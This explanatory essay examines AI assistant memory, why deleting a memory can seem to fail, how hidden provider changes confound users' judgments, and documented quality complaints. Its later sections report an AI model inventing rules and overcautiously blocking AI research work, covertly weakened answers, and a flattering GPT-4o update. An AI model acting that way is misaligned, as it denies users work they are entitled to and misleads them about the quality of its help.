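Users can also ask Gemini to remember a particular fact, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. Google is still changing the controls for checking what Gemini remembers. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) described an unfinished page for text and images that users had explicitly asked Gemini to save.

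Two weeks later, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on a new summary of what Gemini remembers, which users can correct or delete. Google officially offers it to American adults with a paid plan. The news site Android Authority also found it working on a free account outside the United States, but only in a browser, not in the Gemini mobile app. A user might therefore find the control on one device but not on another.

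| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gathers memories | On request, on its own during chats, or from past chats in the background | On request or on its own, during chats | On request, and from past chats |
| Information from outside chats | Uploaded files and connected apps | Tasks in Cowork, where users delegate work to Claude | Connected Google apps |
| What can remain after the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from that chat | A saved memory from that chat | The same fact in a connected app |

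### Most memories don't come from a request

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users. The participants requested their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT's memory tool, called bio, leaves a standard message in these records whenever it updates memory. The researchers traced each message back to what the user had just typed. They found 2,050 memory entries, which came from 65 of the 80 participants.

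The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget" to find out who had initiated each memory entry. Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed an explicit request. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent on its own.

A keyword search could miss an unusually worded memory request or count a question about how to store rice as one. The paper's listed trigger words are all English, but about two thirds of the participants lived outside the United States, mostly in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Still, the overall result would not change much unless the search had missed hundreds of requests.

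Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which counted more memories, also found that few were requested by users. It collected 12,112 memories from 766 of the roughly 1,200 users who had donated their records, and only 0.6 percent showed any sign that the user had asked for them. That is about 70 memories, whereas the 4 percent rate in the smaller count would have meant about 500. The methods may explain part of the gap, because Garimella had the language model GPT-5 label the memories. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors.

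These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that saved memories relied on strong cues. Both could be true if a plain statement such as "I'm vegetarian" counted as a strong cue. In that case, users caused most of their saved memories by mentioning things in passing, without deciding what ChatGPT should remember.

About 65 percent of the memories in Garimella's collection were mundane, such as a current project or a preferred style of working. These can still affect many replies, as with "User wants concise replies, preferably with bullet points." A note like this can work much like a custom instruction, except that the user never wrote it and may not know it exists. A user who later finds ChatGPT's answers too short may try rewording their requests, when deleting the note would be more direct.

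Both studies examined entries from the older system of saved notes, so they don't show how often the newer version of dreaming writes memories without a request. That version runs in the background and doesn't need a request.

### Do memories match what users said?

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in the user's own context. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measured the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, and they included ChatGPT's earlier memories in that history. The figure was 63 percent when they compared each memory only with the user's messages from the same conversation, and 47 percent when they compared it only with the message that triggered it.

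Matching words are also weak evidence that a memory means the same thing as the user's message. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The memory repeats the band's name, but the participant hadn't said they liked it. They probably did, but they could have been choosing music for someone else.

In their other, more informative test, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time.

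| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of memories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | The user asks for help preparing for a job interview, and the memory records the interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | The user asks for cheap meals that give more energy, and the memory says he wants to improve his energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | The user asks for bands like Nirvana, and the memory says the user likes Nirvana |
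| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | The user asks for a cover letter, and the memory records a name that isn't in the message |

The last example shows that an unsupported memory may still be correct. The user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see and that may have contained the name. The 65 participants with memories had about 32 each, and 9 percent of memories fell into the bottom two categories, so each person had about three doubtful memories on average. Some of those would be correct for the same reason.

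Neither test checks whether a memory was true of the user. If someone asks for vegetarian recipes because a guest is coming to dinner, a note that the user wants vegetarian recipes would accurately reflect the conversation but could still distort their dinner suggestions for months.

### What users think memory is

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly in their twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked, and found four mental models. "RAG" means fetching stored text and adding it to the context.

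| What participants believed | What they did or feared | What ChatGPT does now |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts for one chat | Opened a new chat to "reset" the assistant | A new chat leaves out the old conversation but may bring in memories from it |
| Chats become part of the model's training data | Feared that private details could reach other users | Memories can affect the user's replies without any training, though OpenAI may also train on chats |
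| The assistant summarizes chats and keeps selected points | One thought a user could direct this by saying "remember" | This is roughly correct |
| No clear idea | One hadn't used memory, and another didn't know whether it existed | ChatGPT can save and use memories without a request |

The belief that memory lasts for one chat was correct for ChatGPT until OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024. Opening a new chat is still good advice when an assistant gets stuck on a flawed instruction, because the new context doesn't include the old conversation, but it fails if the product has saved the instruction. For example, a user might ask for spicier food, regret it and open a new chat. If ChatGPT has saved "User likes spicy food", it may suggest spicy food again, and the user has no explanation for why the new chat didn't help.

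A reset, like a rewording, can also seem to work when it has no effect, because people usually open a new chat after a bad reply, when the next one is likely to be better anyway.

Some participants believed that chats become training data. One worried "that this data is being used for training from the very beginning". This fear has some basis, but someone who thinks memory works through training might see little reason to delete a memory. Facts are hard to remove from a trained model, so they might expect the memory to keep affecting replies forever, even after they deleted it.

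Some interview participants protected their privacy by withholding or disguising personal details. If a user invents a job or a city, the product may save it as a fact and tailor later replies to it. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possible side effect.

Knowing more about technology helped only partly. Participants who thought the assistant selects and summarizes information often had some technical experience, but an AI researcher in the study had never used the memory feature. The study had only 18 participants, too few to show how common each belief is.

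In *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), 20 users described ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and lacking emotion. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had remembered about them. This reaction makes sense if nearly all memories come from passing remarks, since people can't easily predict which remarks ChatGPT will save without being asked.

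The memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined don't fully support the users' description. In conversations that produced at least one memory, only about 9 percent of the 22,971 user messages triggered an entry, and some of the entries were doubtful. A user who thinks that ChatGPT never forgets may assume that it is taking into account an old remark for which it has no entry.

### A deletion that seems to fail

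Suppose the vegetarian user starts eating meat again. They open ChatGPT's settings and delete the saved memory "User is vegetarian". That evening they ask what to cook, and ChatGPT suggests a lentil curry. When they ask again the next day, it suggests a mushroom risotto. They conclude that the delete button does nothing.

The button did delete the memory, but ChatGPT had two other copies of the fact. One is in a chat from last spring, still in the user's history, where they mentioned being vegetarian. The other is in the memory summary, which describes them as a vegetarian who likes quick meals. Either copy can put the word "vegetarian" back into the context. OpenAI warns that deleting a saved memory doesn't remove mentions of the same information from past conversations.

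To see why this is misleading, suppose ChatGPT suggests a meatless dinner 95 percent of the time when the context includes the user's old diet and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that any one of the three copies is enough to put the diet into the context.

| What the user has deleted | What remains | Meatless suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Saved memory, summary and old chat | 95% |
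| Saved memory | Summary and old chat | 95% |
| Saved memory and summary | Old chat | 95% |
| All three | Nothing | 40% |

Deleting the saved memory alone has a contingency of zero, so the user is right that it made no difference. But they mistakenly conclude that deletion doesn't work, when deleting all three copies lowers the rate by 55 percentage points.

Even a careful test could lead to the wrong conclusion. If the user removed one copy at a time and restored it before removing the next, each copy would seem to have no effect, because the remaining copies would produce the same behavior. If the user instead deleted the copies one after another, nothing would change until the last one was gone. They might then believe that only the last step, such as deleting the old chat, mattered, and tell other people to skip the rest. Someone who deleted the copies in a different order would credit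 a different step.

Deleting everything might not convince them either. ChatGPT would still suggest a meatless dinner 40 percent of the time, because many people eat lentils and mushrooms. Deletions can also take time to take effect, so a test on the same evening may be too early.

In practice, ChatGPT won't find every copy for every question, so deleting one might slightly reduce the number of vegetarian suggestions, but the user would need to see many replies to notice.

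OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to check the summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't permanently erase the fact, because the old chats remain and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. If the outdated fact is that the user doesn't eat meat, it might be easier to tell ChatGPT that they now do. Unlike a deletion, this gives the model a correction to weigh against the older information.

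Gemini users can run into the same problem. To remove something that Gemini learned from a connected app, they have to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app. Google explains that Gemini might otherwise find the information again in the app or in an old chat. If they delete the original email or photo instead, Gemini may not reflect the change for days.

Claude's memory feature now handles deleted chats differently. In an older version, Claude kept a summary of the user's chats, updated within 24 hours, and Anthropic removed deleted chats from it. In the current version, memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, and the user has to delete them separately. A user who correctly learned from the older version that deleting a chat makes Claude forget it would now be wrong.

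### A stored fact may go unused

Finding a fact in memory doesn't show that it influenced a reply. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from more than 20,000 simulated conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. In about half, the researchers gave the assistant five ordinary facts about the user and said they came from earlier sessions. One user, for example, worked in hospital payroll from 7 a.m. to 3:30 p.m.

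An assistant counted as having used the facts if it repeated at least two content words from them that the user hadn't yet written. Assistants that had never received the facts were scored the same way, and any match from them had to be a coincidence.

| Assistant | Matches with the facts | Matches without the facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.6% | 27.5% | 53.1 points |
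| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.9% | 17.6% | 57.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.4% | 18.0% | 39.4 points |
| GPT-6-luna | 40.1% | 11.0% | 29.1 points |

The percentages cover whole conversations of up to ten exchanges. Assistants repeated the facts less often in their first reply, where the match rate was 52.4 percent with the facts and 10.1 percent without them.

The first column overstates real use because it includes coincidences. If coincidences were equally common in both groups and independent of real use, the corrected rate would be (0.806 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275), or about 73 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 33 percent for GPT-6-luna. The measure could also miss real use. For example, an assistant might suggest an evening class because of the user's working hours without repeating any of the words.

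Leaving out a fact was often reasonable. The researchers chose mundane facts that would fit any scenario, and a payroll job has little to do with most questions. Assistants might use a fact that matters more, such as an allergy, more often. On the other hand, the assistants in the simulation always had the facts in their context, while a commercial product first has to select a memory and may not select the relevant one.

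These steps make a single test unreliable. Suppose a product adds a memory to the context for 80 percent of the requests where it would help, and the model acts on it 75 percent of the time. The memory would affect 60 percent of those replies (0.80 × 0.75). A user who saves a preference and checks it once would, four times out of ten, wrongly conclude that saving had failed. The result would also depend on the model, so a memory could seem to stop working after the user switched models.

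A memory can also affect a reply without appearing in it. In the simulation, assistants with the facts wrote messages about 14 words shorter, from an average of about 250. A user who noticed slightly shorter replies would have little reason to suspect a stored note about their job.

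## Hidden layers and simultaneous changes that confuse cause and effect

Suppose a user deletes a saved note about their job, and the next day the assistant's replies are longer. The deletion could be the reason, but the provider might also have edited the system prompt overnight, or the user might just have happened to get a few long replies. What the user sees combines all three:

observed change = effect of the user's action + effect of whatever else changed + chance

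Asking the same question many times reduces the part due to chance. It doesn't reduce the part due to changes in the system, because every new reply comes from the changed system. A user who collected 400 replies before an update and 400 after it could measure the total change quite precisely and still attribute it to the wrong cause.

### What else can change

Providers can change the text and settings around a model at any time. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that this line, combined with other prompt edits, made the agent worse at coding, and that the company removed it four days later. In March, Anthropic had also lowered the default "reasoning effort" (how long the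 model thinks before it acts) from high to medium.

The model can change too, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, or the product can send a request to a different model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes an automatic router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that smaller "mini" versions would also take over when a user reached the message cap and stay until the limit reset. Someone who rephrased a question just after reaching the cap would have changed the model as well as the wording.

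Experiments and faults may affect only some requests. Meta tested its heart-trained chatbots on randomly chosen users. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning a change on or off, and was removing 80 more. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

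Safety measures can also change replies without the user's knowledge. OpenAI says ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned off memory or personalization. OpenAI also warns that the list of sources under a personalized reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that users got no notice when this happened. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, and estimated it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An outcry followed within hours of the release, and the company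 then decided to make the safeguard visible.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly and block few harmless requests. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now visibly switch flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

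### Confounding, interaction and redundancy

Suppose a user takes an action, such as adding an instruction, around the time of a hidden change. Let Y(a, h) be the rate of good replies, where a is 1 if the user has taken the action and h is 1 if the hidden change has happened. The user compares the replies from before both events with the replies from after both:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

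The first bracket is the effect of the user's action in the changed system. The second is the effect the hidden change would have had without that action. The user observes only the total on the left.

Confounding occurs when a user mistakes the effect of another change for the effect of their own action. For example, a user adds "double-check the cooking times" to their custom instructions in the same week as a model update. The old model gave good recipes 60 percent of the time, and the new one gives them 75 percent of the time with or without the instruction. The user credits the instruction for the improvement of 15 percentage points, but all of it came from the update.

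Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the instruction added 10 points in a week when a serving fault subtracted 10, the user would see no change and might delete a useful instruction. They could separate the two effects by switching the instruction on and off several times after the update, so that the replies with and without it come from the same version of the system.

Claude Code users could have made this mistake in April 2026. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, and on April 10 it fixed a bug that had made the agent forgetful. A developer who rewrote all their standing instructions in frustration on April 6 could have seen much better results over the next week and taken them as seemingly convincing evidence that the new instructions were responsible.

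An interaction occurs when the effect of the user's action depends on a hidden layer, such as the system prompt. Suppose a user asks the assistant to explain why each cooking step matters. The table uses invented figures to show how often the assistant gives these explanations under two system prompts.

| | No length limit in the system prompt | Limit of 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Without the user's instruction | 20% | 10% |
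| With the user's instruction | 80% | 15% |

The instruction adds 60 points under the first system prompt and only 5 under the second. One user could report that it works and another that it is useless, and both could be right. If the provider switched from the first prompt to the second, an instruction that had worked for months would suddenly stop working.

GPT-5's launch may have produced a real interaction of this kind. According to the news article *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, the router kept choosing less capable variants unless users added phrases such as "think harder". If so, the phrase could improve an answer by changing which model wrote it, and would have helped much less when the user had already selected the stronger model by hand. People who learned the phrase that day had found something that worked, but could easily have concluded that it worked because encouragement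 makes a model try harder.

Leaving a session idle for more than an hour triggered the forgetfulness bug in Claude Code, but users didn't think of this as an action. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the developer returned. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A developer who came back from a long lunch, typed a new request and got a confused response had good reason to blame the request.

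Redundancy occurs when two inputs each produce the same behavior. Suppose a user requests short answers in their custom instructions, and the product has also saved the memory "User wants concise replies". The table shows the share of short replies, again with invented figures.

| | Memory kept | Memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction kept | 90% | 90% |
| Instruction removed | 90% | 30% |

Removing either input alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lowers the share by 60 points. The three copies of the vegetarian user's diet caused the same problem, but here the user wrote only one of the two inputs and may not know that the other exists.

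Ablation can also miss redundant instructions. After the problems in April, Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt to measure each line's effect. This works well for finding a single harmful line, but finding two lines that both ask for brevity could require removing them together, since either one alone may keep responses short. A prompt with 20 lines has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

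### When users change along with the assistant

Users can also change their own behavior in response to the assistant, which affects its replies. For example, an assistant that starts giving short answers may lead a user to write shorter, less detailed messages. The answers then become vaguer, and the user puts less effort into the next message. If the provider later restores the longer answers, the user's messages may still be too short to get good ones. The user would reasonably conclude that the assistant had not changed back.

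People adapt their writing to a system, and this can help them. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, it helped the participants who used the newer image generator.

The team investigating Codex found user habits that could have made results worse. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues. This feature, called compaction, saves users from starting again, and a growing share of sessions used it. But the team's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time. The team recommended simple setups and short, focused conversations.

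A developer who had gotten used to never starting a new conversation could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model. Tibo and the Codex team wrote that new features had encouraged some of these changes in behavior, so users aren't solely to blame. Their findings concern how developers organized their work and don't show that anyone's writing style had changed.

### Complaints that an assistant got worse

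In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving code unfinished. In December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it hadn't updated the model since November 11. According to one popular theory, the date in its system prompt led the model to imitate people who slow down before the winter holidays. The developer Rob Lynch tested this and reported slightly shorter replies when the prompt gave a date in December instead of May, but others failed to reproduce the result. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version intended to reduce the laziness, and nobody confirmed the "winter break" theory.

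After GPT-5 launched, users complained that the new model was disappointing. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher", GPT-5's router, had been down for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to show more clearly which model was answering. One user quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5s Are Alive* didn't know how to evaluate the product, asking "What is gpt5? what is the underlying router?"

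Those users were right that something was wrong, but the fault doesn't explain all of their disappointment. The same reply can seem worse to someone who expected a revolution, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) argues that the companies' promises had made a letdown more likely.

Anthropic took much longer to confirm faults in Claude that summer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the first bug to August 5, and the company described it publicly on September 9, five weeks later. By then a second bug had come and gone. The full postmortem followed on September 17 and described three faults:

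- the routing error;
- a misconfiguration that corrupted some replies, which The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says could contain odd characters or broken code;
- a compiler bug that interfered with how the software chose the next token.

Some users had accused Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, but the dated faults do explain why the complaints were so inconsistent, since each fault affected different models and hardware at different rates.

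A simple calculation shows why even the worst hour could be hard for one person to recognize. Suppose that 10 percent of replies normally fail, and that the fault raises this to 40 percent for the 16 percent of requests it affects. The overall failure rate becomes:

0.84 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.148

If the fault struck requests at random, a user who sent 20 would see about three failures instead of two, but about a third of users would see three or more even without the fault. If the faulty requests all came from the same 16 percent of users, however, those users would see about eight failures in 20 while everyone else saw two. The two groups would then disagree about whether Claude was broken, and each would be sure it was right.

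### Claude Code in 2026

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 involved three separate changes over seven weeks.

| Change | Began | Ended | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Lower coding quality |

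Anthropic explained the first change, a lower default effort setting, in a message inside the product. It later added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer, but most users kept the new default. People may not connect an announced change with the worse work they see a week later.

Many of these users suspected that another change was to blame, one that hid the model's reasoning from the screen. Boris (bcherny), a member of the Claude Code team, replied that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The users were wrong about the mechanism but close to the truth, because the agent was reasoning less by default and, in some sessions, also losing its earlier reasoning.

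Even the official explanation didn't explain every user's problem. After reading five transcripts from one user, bcherny found that all the requests used high effort, so the lower default couldn't be the cause. In the turns where the model invented facts, it had produced no reasoning. The team suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. If that user had read only the list of three causes, they might well have picked the wrong one.

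Anthropic had trouble finding the causes. It began investigating in early March, but at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the forgetfulness bug harder to find, one of them by suppressing it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. Even with access to the code, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of that bug. It believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected, which they had reported as a separate problem.

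The last of the three changes lowered the score on one broad test by 3 percent. If that meant the success rate fell from 80 to 77 percent, a developer would need about 2,900 tasks with the line and 2,900 without it to detect the difference reliably, and the line was in place for only four days. Some people may have noticed larger effects on particular kinds of work, but others who complained that week were probably just unlucky.

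Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change. In the meantime, users had assumed that they were causing the problem, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Others blamed the company, and Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. People who blamed themselves had a reason to keep changing their prompts, and anyone who did so shortly before a fix could have wrongly credited the new prompt for the improvement.

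### Complaints without a clear cause

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. OpenAI investigated and found no single large cause. Six and a half weeks after the launch, the team reported several smaller problems, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users would have noticed this easily and found it hard to blame on their own wording.

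The team also ruled out several suspected causes. Neither recent edits to the system prompt nor two extra newline characters accidentally added to each request had made Codex worse. Users said tasks were taking longer, although the system's response time had generally improved. In a few of the sessions they reported, however, the model had been retrying tasks and waiting longer each time. Those users could have been right about their own sessions even though response times had improved overall.

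The report missed another problem, which an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change in a version released on October 1, 2025. The developer reported the cause, with measurements, on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault had lasted 100 days, including the company's entire investigation, so a provider's failure to find a cause doesn't prove that users imagined the problem.

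Complaints about Gemini remain unconfirmed. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the news site Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 percent said Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20 percent said it hadn't, and 14.6 percent weren't sure. One reader estimated that the answers had become about five times less comprehensive and believed Google had configured Gemini to use less computing power.

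Those votes came from readers who chose to answer a question about whether Gemini was getting worse, so they don't represent users in general. Walker (2026) explains in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* that Google had also recently announced new limits for people on its free and cheapest plans. The limits could have confounded the results by changing what some users received, or by annoying them enough to make them judge the same answers more harshly.

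In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially AI research. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports the company's denial. According to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the company had limited version 5.2's ability to do some AI research, but said that this made the model less capable without secretly spoiling anyone's work. The spokesperson attributed some of the other behavior to excessive caution, with Claude holding too firmly to rules it had made up during long tasks.

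The complaints covered very different things, including a dating company's matching software, so they may not share a cause. Some accusers relied on Claude's admissions, which are weak evidence. But it wasn't unreasonable to suspect hidden limits, because Fable 5 had launched with one five months earlier. To a user, a deliberately weakened answer, an overcautious one and an ordinary mistake can look the same.

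### Were users right?

These cases are the best available test of the idea that users often detect a change but misjudge its cause. The last column shows the time from the start of the problem to the first public explanation, except for Codex, where the time starts at the launch that coincided with the complaints.

| Case | What some users suspected | What emerged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | The model slows down in December | Laziness acknowledged, theory never confirmed | None |
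| GPT-5, 2025 | The new model is weak | The router had failed | 1 day |
| Claude, 2025 | Deliberate weakening | Three faults, intent denied | 5 weeks |
| Codex, 2025 | A steady decline | Several small problems, then another found by an outsider | 6.5 weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Hidden reasoning, or their own mistakes | Three product changes | 7 weeks |
| Gemini, 2026 | Less computing power | No confirmed cause | None |
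| Claude, 2026 | Deliberate sabotage | Sabotage denied, some limits acknowledged | Unresolved |

The two Claude episodes with postmortems best support the idea. In both, users reported real problems before the company could explain them, and popular explanations were wrong or only partly right. With GPT-5, users noticed the problem, and some discovered a remedy, "think harder", that may have worked. In the other cases, it is still unclear how much there was to detect.

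Users' success in detecting problems is also easy to overestimate. Some people complain about assistants every week, so whenever a new fault appears, someone will already have been saying that the product had got worse. Companies rarely publish a postmortem when they find nothing, so the well-documented cases are mostly those where the users were right. To measure how well complaints indicate changes, researchers would need the contingency, which is the rate of complaints when something has changed minus the rate when nothing has. Providers have the records to calculate this, but none of these accounts includes it.

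Thousands of complaints can reveal a fault that no individual could reliably detect, and Anthropic credited users' reports and reproducible examples with helping it find the bugs in Claude Code. Explaining a fault is harder, because users can't compare systems that differ in only one respect. Another person's experience isn't a controlled comparison either. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask the same questions from their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time without any user history but 35 percent of the time in people's accounts. If one user posts that an assistant has got worse and another replies that it works fine, they may have different models, settings or stored histories.

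## Can people notice when an assistant is personalized to them?

Two people comparing their experiences with an assistant may be getting answers based on different stored histories. Before either can work out which of their actions shaped a reply, they have to notice that the reply was personalized.

People can miss personalization or see it where there is none. Suppose a user reads 100 replies, 50 of which drew on stored information about them. The user correctly identifies 40 of those 50 as personalized, a hit rate of 80 percent, but also believes that 35 of the other 50 were personalized, a false-alarm rate of 70 percent. The hit rate alone overstates how well this user can tell the difference, because they call most replies personalized either way. The contingency between personalization and their belief in it is only 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

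Most experiments measure noticing less directly, by giving one group a personalized chatbot and another group an ordinary one, then asking everyone how tailored it seemed. High ratings from the ordinary group suggest that people see personalization where there is none, and the gap between the groups' ratings shows how well people can tell the difference. To compare gaps on different scales, researchers divide each gap by the typical spread of ratings within a group and call the result d. A randomly chosen person from the personalized group has a 50 percent chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group when d is 0, and about a 76 percent chance when d is 1.

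Users may also notice that a reply is tailored to them without knowing why. If an assistant suggests "a quick meatless dinner, since you work late", the user can tell that it has information about them, but not whether that information came from a saved memory, an old chat, their custom instructions or a connected calendar. The experiments below mostly test whether people notice personalization, not whether they can trace it to something they did.

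### Personal facts stand out

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and any order was defensible. Each participant then discussed the ranking with a GPT-5.4 chatbot and ranked the companies again. The chatbot argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

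For half of the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to a fact about their life from a questionnaire, such as their job or income. Separately, for half of the participants, it matched its style to their score on a short personality test, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emoji. The other half in this second split got plain sentences in a flat tone. Everyone got the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments.

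Participants rated whether the recommendations seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them. The average rating was 3.39 out of 7 without the personal facts and 5.57 with them (d = 1.46). A randomly chosen participant from the group with the facts would give a higher rating than one from the group without them about 85 percent of the time.

Participants were much worse at noticing style. When they rated whether the chatbot's way of communicating felt similar to their own and tailored to them, the average was 4.72 for the flat style and 5.23 for the matched style (d = 0.33). This means that a random person who got the matched style would rate it higher than a random person who got the flat style about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if style made no difference. Even people who got the flat style rated it above the midpoint of the scale. Their ratings were partly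 justified, because every version of the chatbot received the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. A chatbot that responds to what someone has just said can feel tailored even if its style doesn't match their personality.

The style matching was also weaker to begin with. The researchers had another language model rate the transcripts without being told which version of the chatbot had produced them, and it also rated the personal facts as more obvious. Its d, based on the reported statistics, was about 1.7 for facts and 0.7 for style. The difference in participants' ratings was close to the model's for facts but only about half the model's for style. This comparison is rough because the model rated each transcript three times, which probably made its ratings less noisy than one person's.

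The personal facts also affected decisions. Among people who got them, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and they moved further toward the chatbot's order. Both groups rated the chatbot about the same on seven measures, including its intelligence, its correctness and their trust in it. But the people who got the personal facts felt more influenced by it, averaging 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46.

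Style matching had no reliable effect on decisions, and the facts had only a limited one. When participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, their ratings shifted toward the company the chatbot favored by almost exactly the same amount with and without the facts. Participants also had no real money at stake.

The conditions made personal facts unusually easy to notice. Participants had filled in the questionnaire shortly before the conversation, and the chatbot had instructions to mention a personal fact in every reply. A commercial assistant may use something the user mentioned months ago without saying so.

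### Five days with a personalized chatbot

Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you*, tested personalization over a longer period. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. For some participants, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. For others, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, or a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in before the trial.

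At the end, both personalized groups rated the chatbot as more personalized than the control group did (d = 0.67 for the group with conversation summaries and 0.79 for the group with questionnaire summaries). People clearly noticed, but the differences were only about half as large as the effect of personal facts in the stock experiment. One possible reason is that the stock chatbot had to name a fact every time.

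Noticing personalization didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot. The average closeness score was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with conversation summaries and 4.22 with questionnaire summaries. Closeness grew at about the same rate over the five days in all three groups, including the control group, whose chatbot had no memory. A user who feels closer to an assistant after a week might therefore be wrong to credit its memory.

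Participants seemed less aware of changes in their own behavior. The number of personal disclosures in their messages grew faster from session to session among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but those people did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group. This finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the effect was small.

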